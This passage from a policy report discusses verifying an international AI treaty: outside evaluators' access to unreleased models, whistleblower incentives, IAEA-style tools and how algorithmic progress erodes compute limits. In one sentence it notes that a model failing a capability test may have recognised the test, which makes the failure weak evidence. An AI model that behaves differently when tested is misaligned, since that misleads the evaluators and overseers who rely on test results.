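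Work in 2025 and 2026 has done more to improve evaluators' access than to solve these problems. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The evaluators will be able to test unreleased models, which matters because companies have stronger models than the ones they release. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best released model. But this access depends on the company's consent. In September, Chen and Li relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

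MIRI thinks AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development. MIRI campaigns for such an agreement, so it has a reason to stress the gap. But companies without that motive also treat a model's failure on a test as weak evidence that it lacks the capability when the model may have recognised the test.

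### Interviews and whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal what logs and tests miss, such as a copied file or a training method. MIRI suggests arranging interviews with them in advance. A state could not easily refuse a routine meeting, and nobody would attract suspicion by attending one.

A smaller secret run needs a smaller staff, which makes a report less likely. If 20 people know about a project instead of the 200 in the earlier example, and each still has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report falls from 87 per cent to 18:

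1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Protecting whistleblowers could make up much of the difference. If asylum, money and a safe channel raised each person's chance of reporting to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 people reported would be 64 per cent. These measures would be a modest expense for a treaty, though no foreign government can protect the relatives a whistleblower leaves behind.

Inspectors could also check declarations against outside information, as the IAEA does. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI and judged a public database of news, papers, patents and shipping data to be among the easiest to adapt, because it requires nobody's consent. A compulsory inventory of hardware scored low, because no international body has the power to demand one. Neither tool would reveal a copied file,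 but the database could show, for instance, that a laboratory's best researchers had stopped publishing.

### How optimists and sceptics see the problem

Harack and colleagues are the most confident. They account for rapid progress in algorithms in their five-year estimate, and they note that cryptography already makes the internet work on a global scale. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful that states could verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, because on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, though they say most of the methods they describe would first need years of research.

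If the sixfold annual improvement continued for five years, the example run would need about four H100s. At threefold a year, it would need about 130. Neither extrapolation is reliable that far ahead. But a sceptic could still use the general trend to argue that, before the verification equipment is ready, the hardware needed for the ability a treaty was meant to keep out of reach will fit in a small room.

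The best reply is that the trend depends on research, which a treaty could slow. Tadepalli uses a model, borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a treaty cut research compute to a tenth everywhere and left labour unchanged, progress would run at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain would become roughly 1.9-fold, and after two years the example run would need some 9,000 chips instead of 900. The model is crude, and AI systems that do research themselves could add a great deal of labour. Still, a limit on research compute would give verifiers time that a limit on the size of training runs would not, provided auditors could check how companies used their chips.
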